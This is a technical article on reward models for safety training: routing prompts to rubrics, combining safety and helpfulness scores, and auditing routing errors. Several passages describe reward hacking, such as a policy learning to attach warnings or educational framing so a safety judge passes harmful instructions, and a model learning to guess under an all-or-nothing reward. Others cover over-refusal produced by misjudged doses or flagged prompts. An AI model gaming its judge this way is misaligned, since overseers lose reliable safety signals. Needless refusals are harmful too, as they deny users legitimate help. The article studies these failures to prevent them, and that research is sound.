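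Soft gating does have an advantage when the model being trained can write something between a refusal and a full answer. For example, a response that explains the general idea but leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. It would then beat both the refusal and the full answer at any safety weight between about 0.31 and 0.80. Under hard routing it would never win, because the refusal scores highest on safety and the full answer scores highest on helpfulness. The content policy may call for this kind of response to dual-use questions, and soft gating can reward it without a third category. Soft gating also leaves more room for error in the gate, because the full answer scores highest only when the safety weight is below about 0.31.

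The safety weight needed for refusal to win also depends on the size of the safety gap. If the compliant answer scored −1 on safety instead of 0, refusal would win at any weight above 0.29. ArmoRM rescales all ratings to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the safety gap to about 1 point however dangerous the answer is. An even split across its 19 objectives would give safety a weight of only 0.05. Some of the other ratings may also favor refusing a harmful request, so safety doesn't necessarily need a weight of 0.44, but an even split would still provide little protection.

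### What the experts have learned to reward

ArmoRM's objectives have names, so a developer can at least check the weight on safety. In other mixtures the experts emerge from training and nobody names them in advance. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, trained reward models with 20 such experts and a gate that reads the prompt. They point out that the gate's weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. To find out what it rewards, they measured its contribution to each comparison:

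contribution = gate's weight × (expert's score for one response − its score for the other)

A language model then described what the ten pairs with the largest contributions had in common. In a model trained on a large general preference dataset, one expert favored "Detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections." None of the 20 descriptions mentions refusing harmful requests. If the gate gave this expert most of the weight on a harmful prompt, the reward model would probably reward compliance, although ten pairs can't capture everything an expert does.

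The same experiments suggest that a mistake about a single expert is often harmless. For each expert, the researchers took the comparisons where it contributed most and removed it from the model. On average, this changed the model's choice in 1.3% of those comparisons in the general dataset and 7.9% in a dataset of Reddit posts, because the remaining experts usually agreed. When the researchers left out the training terms that push experts apart, all 20 became nearly identical, and removing one changed 0.02% of choices. If experts are identical, how the gate weights them can neither help nor harm the result, so the gate's mistakes matter more as the experts specialize.

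Gating also makes a reward model harder to inspect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the inner workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork, a reward model with a single score. Skywork's preference between two responses consistently formed late in the network, while the point at which ArmoRM's formed varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective, gated design. But by default the tool approximates ArmoRM's reward with a plain average of the 19 objectives, which leaves out the gate, so the result is weak evidence about the gate itself. In practice, inspection is still difficult because the weights ArmoRM gives its objectives change with the prompt, so testing how it judges cooking questions reveals little about how it judges requests for malware.

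### Choosing after the responses exist

A router that waits for the responses can use evidence that the prompt may hide. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, developed one called the Rule Adapter, which picks five safety rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of responses. To create its training data, a large language model scored both responses under all 100 rules, from 0 to 1. Each rule then got a selection score:

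selection score = |score of response A − score of response B| + γ × relevance of the rule to the prompt

The γ sets how much relevance counts. A rule that both responses satisfy equally can't help to choose between them, so the method looks for rules on which they differ. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict the five best rules without scoring all 100. Li and colleagues used it to label 1,000 pairs by their average score under the chosen rules, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. They tested the result on the safety part of RewardBench:

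| How the researchers labeled the training pairs | Questions to refuse | Harmless questions that sound harmful | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.2% | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Five random rules | 79.9% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 75.7% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| All 100 rules | 81.6% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| **Rule Adapter** | 91.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The "questions to refuse" are the ones in Do Not Answer, one of the test's five parts. The Rule Adapter's overall lead over using every rule is modest, at about 9 of 740 comparisons. The model also got about 8 more of the 250 harmless questions wrong after the extra training than before it.

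If the Rule Adapter chooses the wrong rule, a refusal is still unlikely to score lower than the other response, because every rule in the pool is a safety rule. Both responses would usually score about the same on an irrelevant rule, which would weaken the comparison. Too much caution is a more likely result, and the drop in performance on harmless questions is consistent with that. Each mistake also affects the label of only one training pair. The finished reward model has no router, so it applies what it learned from all the pairs to every prompt.

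*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes BayesianRouter, which chooses between whole reward models. For each prompt and pair of responses, it picks one of four reward models to judge which response is better, then uses that judgment to train the policy with DPO. It starts with what it learned from about 50,000 labeled pairs, where each reward model's choice could be checked against the label. During policy training, it keeps a range of plausible estimates of how useful each model is for different kinds of pairs. For every new pair, it draws one estimate per model at random from these ranges and picks the model with the highest, so it still occasionally tries models whose usefulness is uncertain.

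The table compares it with simpler methods. The AlpacaEval-2 column shows the win rate against the starting model, and the GSM8K column shows accuracy on school mathematics problems. The safety column shows results from a separate test on labeled pairs, which covers only the part of the router that learned before policy training.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | GSM8K | Correct labels on safety pairs |
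|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each test | 61.9% | 74.5% | 97.6% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| Random choice | 58.4% | 73.5% | 92.8% |
| **BayesianRouter** | 63.2% | 75.7% | 96.2% |

Routing beat every single model and the majority vote on general tasks, at the cost of one reward-model call per pair instead of four. On safety it did slightly worse than both the best single model and the vote. Even random choice was right on 92.8% of the safety pairs, because all four are general reward models that usually prefer the safe response. A routing mistake between them costs far less than one between a refusal rubric and a helpfulness rubric. (The test included only pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so real error rates would be higher.)

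### What feedback corrects each gate

A gate can learn from a missed harmful prompt only if its training signal reflects safety. The four designs learn from different things:

| Design | What the gate reads | What it learns from | Does it learn during policy training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMoERM | The prompt | Task labels | No |
| ArmoRM | The prompt | Preferences in existing datasets | No |
| Rule Adapter | The prompt and both responses | Gaps between a judge's safety scores | No |
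| BayesianRouter | The prompt and both responses | Labeled pairs, then the policy's training loss | Yes |

DMoERM's task labels contain no information about harm, but ArmoRM's preference data can contain a great deal if the people or models who compared the responses cared about safety. In the earlier example, the safety weight is 0.4 and compliance leads by 0.08. If the dataset marks the refusal as preferred, the loss at the starting value of β is about 8, and training pushes the safety weight up sharply. If the dataset marks compliance as preferred, the loss is about 0.0003, and training barely changes the gate's weights.

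*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit. Its gate learns to match each expert's share of the credit for a recorded preference. That share is the expert's current weight times the probability it gave to the preference, divided by the sum of these products for all experts. Suppose a safety expert with a weight of 0.4 gives refusal a 90% chance of being preferred, and a helpfulness expert with a weight of 0.6 gives it 10%. If the recorded preference is for refusal, the safety expert gets 0.36/0.42, or 86%, of the credit, and the gate moves toward giving it more weight. If the recorded preference is for compliance, the safety expert gets 7%, and the gate moves toward giving it less.

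HH-RLHF, the dataset with the reversed preferences described earlier, is one of ArmoRM's ten datasets and supplies about 157,000 pairs. Most of its pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one still train the gate to give weight to safety. But if annotators consistently preferred the more willing reply to a certain kind of harmful request, the gate would learn to ignore safety for those requests while achieving a very low loss.

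The Rule Adapter's signal is better at exposing a disguised request, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ sharply under some safety rule even if the prompt sounds innocent. This contrast requires at least one safe response and a judge that can detect the harm. The adapter can also correct old preference labels. Li and colleagues used it to relabel 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and a reward model trained on the new labels scored 93.7% on RewardBench's safety tests, compared with 91.2% for one trained on the human labels. The model trained on the new labels did worse on harmless questions, scoring 89.6% against 94.0%.

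BayesianRouter is the only one of the four that keeps learning during policy training, but its feedback could make a safety miss worse. The router gets a higher reward when the policy's DPO loss is lower, and that loss is low when the policy already favors the response that the chosen reward model preferred. Suppose the policy favors compliance with some harmful prompt by a margin of 1 in the DPO formula. A reward model that correctly prefers the refusal produces a loss of 1.31, while one that prefers compliance produces 0.31. The router then learns to choose the model that shares the policy's mistake. At the start of training, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the reward model prefers, so the feedback doesn't indicate which reward model is right.

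Wu and Lu found that their router learned little about correctness from the policy's loss. They replayed 2,939 pairs with known answers and let different versions of the router choose who labeled each pair. The version that learned only from the policy's loss got 85.7% of the labels right, hardly better than the 84.5% for random choice. The version trained beforehand on labeled pairs alone got 87.9%, and the full router got 88.2%, so nearly all of the full router's gain over random choice came from the labeled pairs.

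## Scoring the response for safety whatever the prompt's label

Most of the routers described so far choose the criteria before the policy generates a response. A wrong label should do less damage if every response also gets a safety score that applies regardless of the prompt's label. Llama 2's low-score override worked this way, and it caught about half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts.

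How the safety score is combined with other scores also matters. In a weighted sum like ArmoRM's, high scores on other criteria can make up for a low safety score. *RVPO* (2026), a paper on combining several rewards, notes that this can also happen with an average, even when the rewards are on the same scale. OpenAI multiplies the scores instead.

### Helpfulness times safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. One reward model scores how well a response keeps to the company's written rules, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. The reward is:

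reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. With invented scores, three responses to a request for criminal instructions might come out like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
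| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The formula ranks the responses correctly without a label marking the prompt as harmful or harmless. If the question were harmless, the full answer would score 1 for safety and earn 0.9, so the same formula would favor answering.

The credit for useful alternatives is important because if every refusal scored 0 for helpfulness, it would tie with the full instructions, and the comparison would give GRPO no training signal. The credit also leaves the safety judge some room for error. Full instructions beat the better refusal only if their safety score is above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, but they beat the flat refusal at anything above 0.11.

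Yuan and colleagues use two prompts to illustrate the problem they wanted to solve. Both ask for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but one reads like an engineering specification and the other begins "Tell me how to". OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 didn't provide the details even in response to the first prompt, but it pointed to professional standards and offered safer kinds of help.

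OpenAI also changed the safety score's rules on illegal activity. The rules used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the response would make harm materially easier. The user's intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The reward models therefore take both the prompt and the final response as input.

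### How the trained models compared

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the main test, every model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. The helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but flat refusals get the lowest score on that scale, so replacing them necessarily produced some of the gain. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts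 and 10 on malicious ones.

People also compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal activity:

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled:** refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| **Controlled:** safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| **Production:** o3 | 85% | 32% |
| **Production:** GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were usually less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

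These results are good evidence that the whole method works better than training a model either to comply or to refuse. They don't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores, because the example answers and the rules changed too. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, adds that the company used the method for GPT-5's chat models as well as its reasoning models.

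An outside test suggests that wording still matters a lot. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models from several companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first on safety multiplied by helpfulness, averaging 0.56 out of 1. A perfect score isn't realistic because malicious prompts allow little safe help. But when the researchers reworded a dual-use prompt, the gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst scores averaged 0.27. Among its safe responses the gap was only 0.08, so most of the variation came from some responses being safe and others unsafe.

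Across all the models, only 53% of the dual-use prompts got a safe response in all five wordings. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Answers that turned the request into a safer task were unsafe 19% of the time. Models may keep to generalities mainly on the riskier prompts, and a single AI judge graded safety, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a safety judge that treats a lack of detail as proof of safety would probably reward some harmful answers.

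Newer models also don't always give partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses biological research prompts, found that GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of dual-use prompts outright and partly complied with 6.8%. A stricter policy for biology could explain this.

### The labels that remain

Safe-completion training removes the choice between rewarding compliance and rewarding refusal, but it still uses labels. As in deliberative alignment, each prompt's safety category determines which specification is used to score safety. Suppose a request for a stranger's home address is mislabeled as erotic content. A judge that checks only the rules for erotic content could score an answer that gives the address as fully safe, and that answer would earn 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 0.

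Yuan and colleagues also describe the reward only for safety-related prompts, so something has to select those prompts first. A disguised request that the selection misses would get whatever reward ordinary prompts get. Their test can't measure this risk because it also contains only safety-related prompts. The automatic safety grader also used the policy for each prompt's category, so a wrong category could hide the same mistake in both training and testing. The human reviewers didn't see the policy, so their ratings are better evidence on this point.

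Multiplying scores doesn't by itself stop the scoring from depending on the prompt's label. *DeShortcut-Align* multiplies the judge's score by a format score, but it still gives the judge different instructions for harmful and harmless prompts.

Labels about the user can matter too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI also trained it to be more conservative about dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The right response to a prompt then depends partly on a flag that may be wrong.

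Developers can also rely less on any single label by comparing different wordings of the same request. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group each request with a version whose answer a program can check. If an open-ended wording earns a higher average reward than the checkable version, an extra training term discourages the responses that earned it. This could counteract the error when a wording is misrouted to a rubric that rewards compliance, provided the developer knows which prompts are versions of the same request and the checkable version has the right answer.

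### A safety judge that reads the policy

If the judge can read the whole policy, nobody has to choose one category for the prompt. Jiang and colleagues built a reward model that takes the conversation, the response and a list of safety rules, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

To make the model's judgments depend on the rules, they trained it on the same conversations under different policies. Sometimes they added a category that made an acceptable response unsafe. In other cases they wrote a strict and a lenient version of a rule and trained the model to respond to the difference. On CoSApien, which tests unfamiliar policies, the model's F1 score was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the next-best classifier. On DynaBench, which has longer and more intricate policies, its lead was smaller, at 75.8% to 73.4%.

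One of their experiments comes close to simulating a wrong specification. They took responses that broke a single rule and changed what the policy said about it:

| Policy given to the model | Violations marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| Includes the rule | 84% |
| Leaves the rule out | 72% |
| Explicitly allows the behavior | 14% |

Jiang and colleagues count the result in the middle row as a limitation because the model doesn't fully follow the policy it receives, but it is a useful safeguard in a pipeline with an unreliable router. If the router supplied rules that didn't mention the harm, the model would still catch most violations. It would catch few if the rules permitted the behavior, as a helpfulness rubric might by telling the judge to reward any complete answer.

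The selection step can also return when a policy is too long for the model. This happened with some DynaBench policies, so the researchers used a keyword search to pick the 20 most relevant categories. The top 10 alone included the violated categories in over 90% of cases. Choosing 20 categories leaves much more room for error than choosing one, but a keyword search could still miss the relevant category when a request avoids the usual vocabulary.

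Jiang and colleagues then trained policies with safety × helpfulness as the reward. With their online training method, all five policies they tested got a better combined score using their reward model than using an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge. But all five were less safe, with an average safety score of 0.81 against 0.90. The better combined score came from higher helpfulness, at 4.80 against 3.61.

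Multiplying the two scores therefore still allows greater helpfulness to make up for lower safety. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.63 overall, while a perfectly safe one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.50. Only a safety score of zero prevents this, so a developer has to decide which violations are bad enough to score zero.

### Criteria that must hold together

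In the sodium bicarbonate example in the first section, a response with a dangerous dose scored 0.32 because it got credit for arithmetic. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures what happens in training when credit like this offsets a serious error, and proposes a remedy called ProRubric. ProRubric sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets all of that group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and a response that triggers it loses the group's points.

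The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge gave both scores.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
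|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised its target score but halved appropriateness. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both. Shortening the weighted-sum model's answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

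Grouping only partly fixes the problem, since appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's. The groups may not need to be strictly all-or-nothing. A version with partial credit within each group reached 36.3, and a single grade for the whole list did as well as ProRubric. In each of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

The choice of groups also matters, because the groups' points still add up. Applying two possible groupings to the sodium bicarbonate rubric gives:

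| Criteria that must hold together | Dangerous dose | Safe dose, no working | Safe dose with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Formula, safe dose and patient's values; explanation and warning | 0 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Formula and patient's values; safe dose, explanation, working and warning | 0.32 | 0 | 0.94 |

The first grouping removes the credit for a response that gives a dangerous dose. The second keeps that credit but removes all the credit for a response that gives a safe dose without showing its working, so the dangerous response now ranks higher. A critical criterion has to be in the same group as the easy points that could otherwise make up for failing it.

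Grouping can't help with misrouting if the wrong rubric has no safety criterion. A developer could add one to every rubric, but a failure clause cancels only its own group, so a harmful answer could still earn points from the other groups. To prevent this, the safety criterion would need to control the whole reward.

In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, one unmet safety-critical criterion sets the reward to zero, and models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and scored 0. That is defensible when the missing item could kill a patient, but if every response in a set scores 0, GRPO gets no training signal. Similarly, when ProRubric put all the criteria in one group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses received identical rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) instead reduces the total smoothly when scores on basic requirements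 are low, to make training more stable.

### What a universal safety score costs

The most obvious drawback of scoring every response for safety is the extra computation. If a run uses 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each, and the router labels 5% of the prompts harmful, scoring only the responses to those prompts requires 8,000 safety judgments, while scoring every response requires 160,000. A small classifier makes this practical, but it may be worse at spotting disguised harm than a large reasoning model that is given the policy.

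False alarms could do more damage, because the judge now scores many responses to ordinary questions. Suppose it consistently treats medication doses as dangerous. A good answer to a nurse's question about a dose then earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal with alternatives earns 0.4. Training favors refusal, just as it would if the router had over-flagged the prompt. With these scores, refusal earns more on average once the judge rejects over 56% of the good answers to a given kind of question.

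Jiang and colleagues' results give some idea of how hard this is to avoid. On OR-Bench, their model had an F1 score of 0.83, and a 20-billion-parameter open safety model had 0.47. Each model judged a made-up response that just agreed to the request, so the scores for real responses could differ.

Relying on one safety judge also creates a weakness that a prompt-only router doesn't have. The policy can't change the first-turn prompt, but it can change its response until the judge accepts it. If the judge passes harmful instructions whenever they come with a warning or an educational framing, training will reward the policy for adding one. This is the more destructive kind of grading error in Gupta and Joshi's review. Jiang and colleagues say they didn't study this kind of exploitation.

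### Why keep specialized rubrics

A general safety score can show that a response is harmless, but often can't show that it is the right one. For example, a curt refusal to a person in despair might be safe, and a judge can mark it down only by using the criteria for a soft refusal. Specialized rubrics also keep the judge's questions small and specific, as Mu and colleagues recommend.

A developer can keep the rubrics and add a safety score that applies to every response. But simply multiplying the rubric score by the safety score fails when a harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless and goes to a helpfulness rubric that gives compliance 1 and refusal 0. The safety score reduces the reward for compliance to 0, but refusal also gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

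*Multi-Reward Hacking* shows how much performance can fall when a reward gives no credit for meeting only the more important goal. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. When the reward required both, a long correct solution earned nothing, while a short correct guess earned full marks. The model learned to guess, and solved 22% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained for correctness alone. When the reward gave partial credit for correctness, and extra for brevity only if the answer was correct, the model solved 58%.

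With safety as the more important goal, the equivalent formula is:

reward = safety × (1 + rubric score) ÷ 2

The table applies both formulas to the two kinds of misrouted prompt, assuming the safety judge is right:

| Reward | Missed harmful prompt: refusal | Missed harmful prompt: compliance | Over-flagged prompt: refusal | Over-flagged prompt: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
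| Rubric × safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety × (1 + rubric) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last formula ranks responses to the missed harmful prompt correctly despite the wrong rubric, but only if the safety judge recognizes the harm. Nobody appears to have tested the formula on misrouted prompts.

None of the formulas corrects the error when a harmless prompt is labeled unsafe. A needless refusal is safe, so a safety score does not favor the full answer over it. Correcting the error requires either a better label or a helpfulness score that also applies regardless of the label.

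## How to audit the routing step

Nothing later in the pipeline corrects a wrong label during training, so a team must look for errors to learn how well its router works. There appears to be no published procedure for auditing a rubric router. Most of the methods needed already exist, though, because content moderators, lawyers and medical researchers have had to estimate how many rare cases a filter missed. The table divides a possible audit into six steps.

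| Step | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Log what the router did | Established in content moderation |
| 2. Estimate the misses among prompts labeled harmless | Established in content moderation, law and medicine |
| 3. Score the same responses under each plausible rubric | A proposal, though researchers have tested judges in similar ways |
| 4. Reword and translate prompts, and look for clusters of misses | Established for safety classifiers, but a proposal for routers in training |
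| 5. Train small models on correct and incorrect labels | A proposal, though researchers compare reward designs this way |
| 6. Set limits and rules for repairs | Alerts and relabeling are established in content moderation; the rules for rolling back a run are a proposal |

Each step measures the router against the written policy, so the team should separately count disputed prompts, on which the policy gives no clear answer.

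### Step 1: Keep a log

For each prompt, the log should record the label, the router's probability for every possible label, the rubric, and the judge's score for each response. It should also record the versions of the router, rubric, judge and written policy, and the training steps at which the prompt appeared. If the label comes from a dataset, the log should include the dataset's name and date.

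*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest. Every day, the system estimates what share of views on the site went to content that breaks a given policy. It stores each sampled item with its label and the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced the label. When the estimate changes, the team can look for the cause by querying the database instead of running a new study.

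The log takes up little storage. A million prompts with 16 responses each, at about 2 kilobytes per response, come to 32 gigabytes of text. The team has to restrict access to the log because some of that text will be harmful.

Auditors can't tell from a log alone which labels are wrong, but they can use it to choose which prompts to read. Prompts that the router labeled harmless but the policy always refuses are good candidates, because the refusals may be a response to a harm that the router missed. This search won't find the harmful prompts that the router mislabeled and the policy already complies with, which are the ones doing damage.

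### Step 2: Look for misses among the harmless labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 prompts, of which 2% are harmful. The router has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless prompts:

| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts** | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| **Harmless prompts** | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| **Total** | 38,600 | 961,400 | 1,000,000 |

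False alarms are easy to measure. About half of the prompts labeled harmful are harmless, so a reader can estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points by checking a random sample of 200 prompts with that label.

The misses are much harder to find because they make up only 0.1% of the prompts labeled harmless. Auditors who read 2,000 of these prompts at random should find about two misses, but one audit in eight would find none. If they found exactly two, the whole dataset could plausibly contain between 120 and 3,500 misses, so recall could be between 85% and 99%.

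Lawyers face the same problem when software sorts documents for a court case. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains that they use the term elusion for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. Yet a sample of that size would contain only two or three of the misses in the example. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can estimate recall.

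The dataset can contain many misses even if an audit finds none. Medical researchers use the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for samples of more than 30: if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. For zero misses in 2,000 prompts, that limit is 0.15%, or about 1,440 of the 961,400 prompts, which is more misses than the dataset actually contains. To show that fewer than 100 remain, people would have to read about 28,800 prompts without finding a miss, which would take 960 hours at two minutes per prompt.

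*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 100 of the 2,000 prompts are in Hindi and none is a miss, the true miss rate for Hindi prompts could still be 3%. When violations on its platforms are too rare to estimate, Meta publishes only an upper limit, and auditors could do the same for routing misses.

**Verification bias.** A team can also get the wrong answer by checking the wrong prompts. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But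 if those people are typical of everyone with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the scan detects only 57%.

A team that mostly reviewed prompts the router had flagged would introduce a bias that is common in medical studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies. Having experts check the flagged prompts and a cheap model check the rest would also be a mistake. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better on both false positives and false negatives.

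The correction that gives 57% is simple, but it is unstable when there are few misses. If biopsies had found two cancers in the normal group instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%; with one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that in a published study of a cervical cancer test, a single missed case would have lowered the corrected figure from 100% to 70%.

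The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were checked. Random sampling within each label meets that condition, but choosing cases because of user complaints or staff hunches doesn't.

**Sampling by risk score.** People can find more misses for the same effort by checking a larger share of the riskier prompts. To identify these, a second model gives each prompt labeled harmless a risk score. The estimate corrects for the uneven sampling, so if people check one in 20 prompts from a group, each miss they find there counts as 20. At Pinterest, this approach raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

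How much it helps depends on the risk score. The table gives two invented cases, each with 2,000 checks and 1,000 misses:

| Risk score | Prompts labeled harmless | Prompts checked | Each miss counts as | Misses, good score | Misses, poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 950 | 700 |
| Middle | 141,400 | 500 | 283 | 40 | 200 |
| Low | 800,000 | 500 | 1,600 | 10 | 100 |

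With the good score, people would find about 48 misses instead of two. The standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 690 to 210, and a random sample would have to be ten times larger to match that. With the poor score, they would still find about 36 misses, but the standard error would be 480, mainly because of the 100 misses with low risk scores. In about 94% of audits, people would find none of these, and in nearly all the others they would find one, which would add 1,600 to the estimate.

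Disguised requests are likely to be in the low-risk group, especially if the risk score comes from the router itself or from a model with similar training data. A safety check on the responses would probably give a better risk score, because it uses evidence that the router didn't have.

The team can also sample too heavily from high-scoring cases. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. In *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues estimated how well image classifiers recognize rare categories with up to ten times fewer labels than other methods. Their method leaves out the lowest-scoring images, and they accept that this may undercount misses. A safety audit shouldn't leave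 out the lowest-scoring cases, because the misses among them may be the best disguised.

**Errors by the auditor.** If a language model does the checking, its false alarms can greatly inflate the number of misses it reports. Dobi and colleagues note that when 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. In the example, such an auditor would report nearly 2,000 misses instead of 1,000. People can remove the false alarms by checking only the few prompts that the model flags.

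Harmful prompts that both the router and the auditor miss are a more serious problem. Suppose the auditor fails to recognize half of the 1,000 missed prompts for the same reason the router did, and recognizes 90% of the others. It would find 450, and the router's recall would appear to be 97.7% instead of 95%. The team can reduce this risk by using an auditor from another developer and by having people read some of the prompts that both models label harmless. It could also plant prompts with known harmful purposes in the data and count how many the router labels harmless. That test doesn't need an auditor, but it covers only the disguises the team can think of.

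### Step 3: Score the same responses under each rubric

Next, the team can find out which labels currently matter. It scores the policy's responses to a sample of prompts under every rubric the router might plausibly have chosen, then counts the prompts whose top-scoring response depends on the rubric. If the router is a language model that writes a rubric for each prompt, the alternatives could be several of its drafts plus the standard rubrics for harmful and harmless requests. Unlike oracle substitution, this test needs no correct labels, so the team can run it before anyone has reviewed the prompts.

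If the same response wins under every rubric, a wrong label can't change which response the update favors most, although it may still change the size of the update or the order of the other responses. If the winner changes, the label determines what the policy learns. The label may still be correct, so the team has to combine this result with the estimate from step 2. If the router missed 1,000 harmful prompts and the winner changes on 15% of them, about 150 can currently train the policy to comply.

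The other 850 may not have had an effect yet because the policy hasn't written a compliant response. To find out, the team can add a refusal and a compliant answer from another model to each group and score them without training on them.

Some changes in an AI judge's verdicts will be noise. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this noise by having judges assess an agent's behavior three times with identical requests, and counted only the changes above that baseline. Across four small commercial models, rewriting the safety policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71%, nearly all in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues observe that a judge that ignored the policy completely would pass the rewriting test, so a team needs both kinds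 of test.

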